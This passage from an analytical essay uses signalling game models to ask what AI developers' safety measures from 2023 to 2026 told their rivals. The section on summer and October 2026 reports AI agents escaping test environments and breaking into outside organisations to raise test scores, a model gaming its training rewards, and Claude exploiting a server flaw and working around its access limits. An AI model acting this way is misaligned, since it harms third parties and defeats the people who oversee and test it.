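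*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states: pausing can be in their own interest if they fear a catastrophe more than losing the race. At some levels of risk, though, they still face a problem of trust because each prefers a joint pause but fears being the only one to pause.

### Partial following, larger sacrifices and audits

A signal can be worth sending even if it often fails. When c is 1 and k is 2, a rival that can't see the leader's actions expects a value of 0.75 and always carries on, but one that can see them follows the leader half the time. If the risk is severe, each slowdown by the rival reduces the two developers' expected losses by 3 at a cost of 1. This argument is much weaker if the danger depends only on the most advanced model and several rivals are close to the frontier.

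A leader can also become more convincing by giving up more, as Daido and Murooka's salesperson did when she passed up a larger bonus. The next table keeps k at 2 and varies the revenue the leader gives up. For the two larger sacrifices, it shows the equilibrium in which the leader's act has the most influence.

| Cost to the leader | Rival's cost 1 | Rival's cost 1.25 | Rival's cost above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
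| 1 | follows 1 time in 2 | follows 1 time in 11 | never follows |
| 2.5 | always follows | follows 7 times in 11 | never follows |
| 4 | always follows | always follows | never follows |

A sacrifice of 2.5 is more than a bluffing leader could gain, so the rival knows that the danger is real. If the sacrifice is 4, the leader acts only when the risk is severe, which is enough to convince the rival with the higher cost, but the leader no longer warns anyone about moderate risks. No sacrifice helps when the rival's cost is above 1.5. As Rosenstock's objection implies, a developer that gives up too much may also fall so far behind that its rivals can ignore it.

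As with the salesperson's bonus, forgone revenue is evidence only if the developer could have earned it, and outsiders rarely know whether a delayed product was ready to sell.

Audits could make some of this sacrifice unnecessary by turning a developer's private judgement into information that others can verify. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without publishing all the evidence behind them. Governments could also require every company to share certain information, so that none would put itself at a disadvantage by going first. He proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example when a lab deceives its auditors about which model they are testing.

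An auditor, too, might achieve more with a vague signal than a precise one. A rival with a cost of 1 would slow down if the auditor certified only that a risk was real, but would carry on if it learned that the risk was moderate. The vaguer certificate works only if leaders who know of a severe risk can't prove how severe it is.

An auditor can confirm that a model behaved dangerously by repeating a test. Confirming that a developer has stopped is far harder, because the auditor must rule out work it hasn't been shown. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with states. A country might have to let others track large amounts of its computing power to prove that it had no hidden AI systems.

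Even a perfect audit changes only what a rival believes, not how much it would lose by slowing down. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Labs do slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their discoveries at once, since none can then get ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also proposes changing incentives directly, by having competitors share the prize or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm. The threat of liability can deter a developer even though an existential disaster might leave no court to enforce it.

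## 2023 to 2026: what developers' costly safety measures have told their rivals

An experimenter can hide a project's value from followers and count how often they copy the leader. Nobody can run that experiment on AI developers, so an observer has to infer what rivals learned from a safety measure using dates, public statements and what the rivals already knew. Most cases so far involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The table covers the simpler questions about seven measures.

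| Measure | Freely chosen? | Known cost | When rivals could see it | Response traceable to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, until March 2023 | Yes | Early revenue | Mostly afterwards | None |
| Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | Safeguards, but no pause | At once | Similar policies elsewhere, perhaps in part |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos, April to June 2026 | Yes | Two months of general sales | At once | None by rivals |
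| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | No | Nearly three weeks off the market | At once | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Yes, under pressure | At least two weeks of some training | From August 18 | None |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Yes, under pressure | Several weeks of some training | From August 31 | None |
| Anthropic cuts live internet access in internal tests, October 2026 | Yes, under pressure | Unpublished | From October 9 | None |

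It is harder to tell whether a developer with no private worries would have taken the same safety measures, and what else could explain how its rivals behaved.

### Holding back the first Claude

CSET contrasted two ways developers had tried to show they were careful. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a product of similar ability. CSET classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it couldn't recover later, and argued that this made its commitment to safety more credible.

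Delaying a launch can be a stronger signal than publishing a system card, because a careless company could also publish a card unless outsiders could check its contents. But Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was meant to show that it didn't want to start a race, and a rival could believe that without thinking AI any more dangerous than before. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still unreleased. Rivals also can't easily see a product that a company hasn't launched, or tell whether it was ready.

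Some critics doubt that the restraint was ever a policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and later released models it described as at the frontier. If so, rivals had reason to discount its later assurances.

### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

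In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective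 regulation.

Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. In Hermalin's terms, the promise was a party the leader could still cancel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company credit for admitting the change openly instead of breaking its word just before a release. A rival could learn from the change how Anthropic behaves under competition, but little about the risk, because a developer would have dropped the promise if it had come to think the danger was small, or if it thought the danger was large but that pausing alone was useless.

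The new policy replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix for them:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures,** it will match them, and delay until it can.
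- **If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost,** it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A delay under the first commitment would be fairly weak evidence of danger, because a developer with a long lead loses little by waiting. The second commitment, a promise to follow, could reassure rivals that Anthropic wouldn't exploit their restraint, which matters if each firm will stop only when the others do. But it applies only once every relevant competitor has strong measures, so no single rival can trigger it by going first.

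Of these measures, the evidence that rivals followed is strongest for Anthropic's original policy. Anthropic (2026) says in its own assessment that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built filters like its own against bioweapons requests. The timing is consistent with rivals following Anthropic, but the British government was also asking leading developers to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Such a policy also puts little burden on a developer until a model reaches one of its thresholds.

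Anthropic says it had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments of the risks, and that this mostly failed. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It added the safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Most models of leading by example since 1998 assume that the leader knows the project's value. A leader who acts because she can't rule out a danger knows less than that, so her followers can learn less from her example, even if they interpret it correctly.

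### Withholding Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, treats the decision to withhold it as a response to that danger. Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave access only to selected technology partners, so they could repair their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

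Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach to Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he likened Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells shelters to the people it might fall on. He also suggested that some in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader release.

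Altman was not a neutral judge, since agreeing with Anthropic would have put pressure on OpenAI to hold back its own models. But his objection is serious in theory. If a model's selling point is its skill at finding security flaws, a warning that it is too dangerous to release also advertises it. An unworried developer might give up some sales for that publicity. In the two-developer game of the previous section, a rival could stop following if just over a quarter of unworried developers bluffed, so the rival doesn't have to be sure that a warning is marketing before ignoring it.

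The flaws were better evidence than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. A software maker could check whether a flaw was real, whatever Anthropic stood to gain from finding it, and would have learned just as much if Mythos had gone on sale the same day. Withholding the model added only a sign of how Anthropic weighed the danger against the revenue. That sign weakened when the company released a public version two months later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), although that version had extra safeguards.

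No rival is known to have withheld a model because Anthropic had. OpenAI did slow the release of its Astra model in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this alongside Anthropic's caution. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution partly to preliminary evidence, from its own tests, that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Four months earlier, Altman had dismissed a competitor's warning. Anthropic's example may still have had an indirect influence, because the Preparedness Framework is one of the policies that followed Anthropic's in 2023. OpenAI released Astra in early September, after a short delay.

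The US government responded more clearly than any competitor. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* credits Mythos with a significant shift in federal policy, including a June 2 order to coordinate screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Persuading a government differs from persuading a rival, because a government doesn't lose customers when it takes a warning seriously.

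### A withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. To outsiders, the withdrawal looked much like a developer taking a dangerous product off the market, and it was expensive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

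The withdrawal gave rivals no evidence of what Anthropic knew about the risk, because the company would have had to comply whether it thought the models were harmless or catastrophic.

Rivals might have tried instead to learn what the government knew, but its motives were unclear. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions anxiety about China's access to advanced AI and uncertainty about what the technology can do, and calls the episode the latest development in a dispute between the company and the administration. The Stimson Center warns that officials can use export controls both for safety and to discipline a company that won't cooperate. If a rival had slowed down after June 12, it might have done so to avoid the same treatment.

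### The pauses of summer 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own investigation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the networks of three organisations.

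This is the clearest case of one developer acting on what another had revealed. But OpenAI had disclosed an accident rather than made a sacrifice to prove a point. An embarrassing disclosure is easy to believe, especially when the victims can confirm it. Anthropic's response also required a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the company had an obvious interest in finding out whether its own models had done the same.

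OpenAI announced a more expensive measure on August 18. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

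OpenAI said the work had come at "great cost". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimates that the computing power used to investigate the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. It also reports that OpenAI expected new monitoring to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that frontier research was significantly delayed. Rivals everywhere could see the announcement, which the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026) carried within hours.

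The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* presents OpenAI's pause of some AI training as a test of whether a company will slow down alone, since OpenAI had an upcoming share offering and strong competitors in the United States and China. Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On this reading, a company with these reasons to hurry would stop only if it was worried.

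There are other explanations. TechSpot asks how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision, and notes that OpenAI gave no start or end date for the slowdown. After a public break-in, even a company with no deeper worries would have had to repair its test environments and reassure customers and investors. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence of anything that rivals didn't already know. The hold on the largest run could be stronger evidence because it lasted longer, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the run would otherwise have been ready to start.

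Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious company.

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called it the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Because Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks by the end of August, it probably began before OpenAI's announcement on August 18. Anthropic attributed the pause to its own incidents and told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen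 its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two companies may have taken similar precautions because they had similar accidents in the same month, without either learning anything from the other's pause.

The August post also described costly measures from earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Over the spring, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped building most new features.

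Rivals didn't know about these measures when Anthropic took them, so they couldn't respond. But a measure that rivals can't see is probably not meant to impress them, so it is better evidence of real concern once they learn of it. Outsiders then have only the company's account to go on, though, and the company chooses which episodes to describe. An outside reviewer with access to internal records could help, and Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review of the July and August incidents.

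SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI had halted training, testing and tool use on its top models since September 20, after one of them got out of its test environment and reached the internet. This pause was broader than the one in August, but it too followed an incident that OpenAI had to deal with anyway. No rival is known to have made a decision because of it.

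### Cutting off the internet in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around limits on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

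Tests without the live internet are less realistic, so the suspension had a drawback, though Anthropic didn't quantify it. No product came off sale. A developer with no wider fears about AI might well have done the same to avoid another embarrassing call to a government agency. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact and were much less severe than those it had reported in the summer.

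Rivals could therefore learn more from the report than from the suspension. They could look for the same behaviour in their own models, as Anthropic had done in July. There is no public evidence that any of them changed its tests because of the report.

### Calls for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording. The signatories acknowledged that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, so the petition committed none of their employers to anything.

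The September statements were starker. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he wrote this within days of Astra's release. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he also said the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

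A call for rules that would bind everybody is a weak signal because the rules burden the caller only if they are adopted, and the caller may gain if they hold back its rivals. In the two-developer game, suppose that the leader knows there is no risk and that a rule would slow both developers. If a slower rival is worth 2 to the leader, the leader gains 1 overall from the rule and has a selfish reason to ask for it. If a slower rival is worth only 0.5, the leader would lose 0.5. But if it thinks the rule has a one in a hundred chance of passing, it loses only 0.005 on average by asking, which a little good publicity could outweigh. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause that same week because China wouldn't join one, so developers could ask for a pause with little risk that it would be adopted.

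Sceptics disagree about which of these problems applies. Altman complained in April that some people use safety to keep AI in few hands. Rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones could have that effect. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made nearly the opposite charge, that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the reverse. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

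If Bores is right about the lobbying, it counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to use regulation to hurt smaller rivals, at least in the case of audits, which a large developer could afford more easily than a small one. It would also make OpenAI's warnings less convincing, because audits would help a developer with real evidence of danger to prove it, and OpenAI could have backed up its warnings by supporting audits.

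Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to a race with OpenAI that he considered reckless. He gave up his job and, unlike a developer, had no competitive advantage to gain if a rival slowed down, so his resignation is better evidence of sincere fear than a signature on a petition. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said he believed the company was trying its best. The two men had much the same fear but disagreed about whether Anthropic was acting responsibly, so a rival could learn more from the resignation about Coxon's view of his employer than about the size of the risk.
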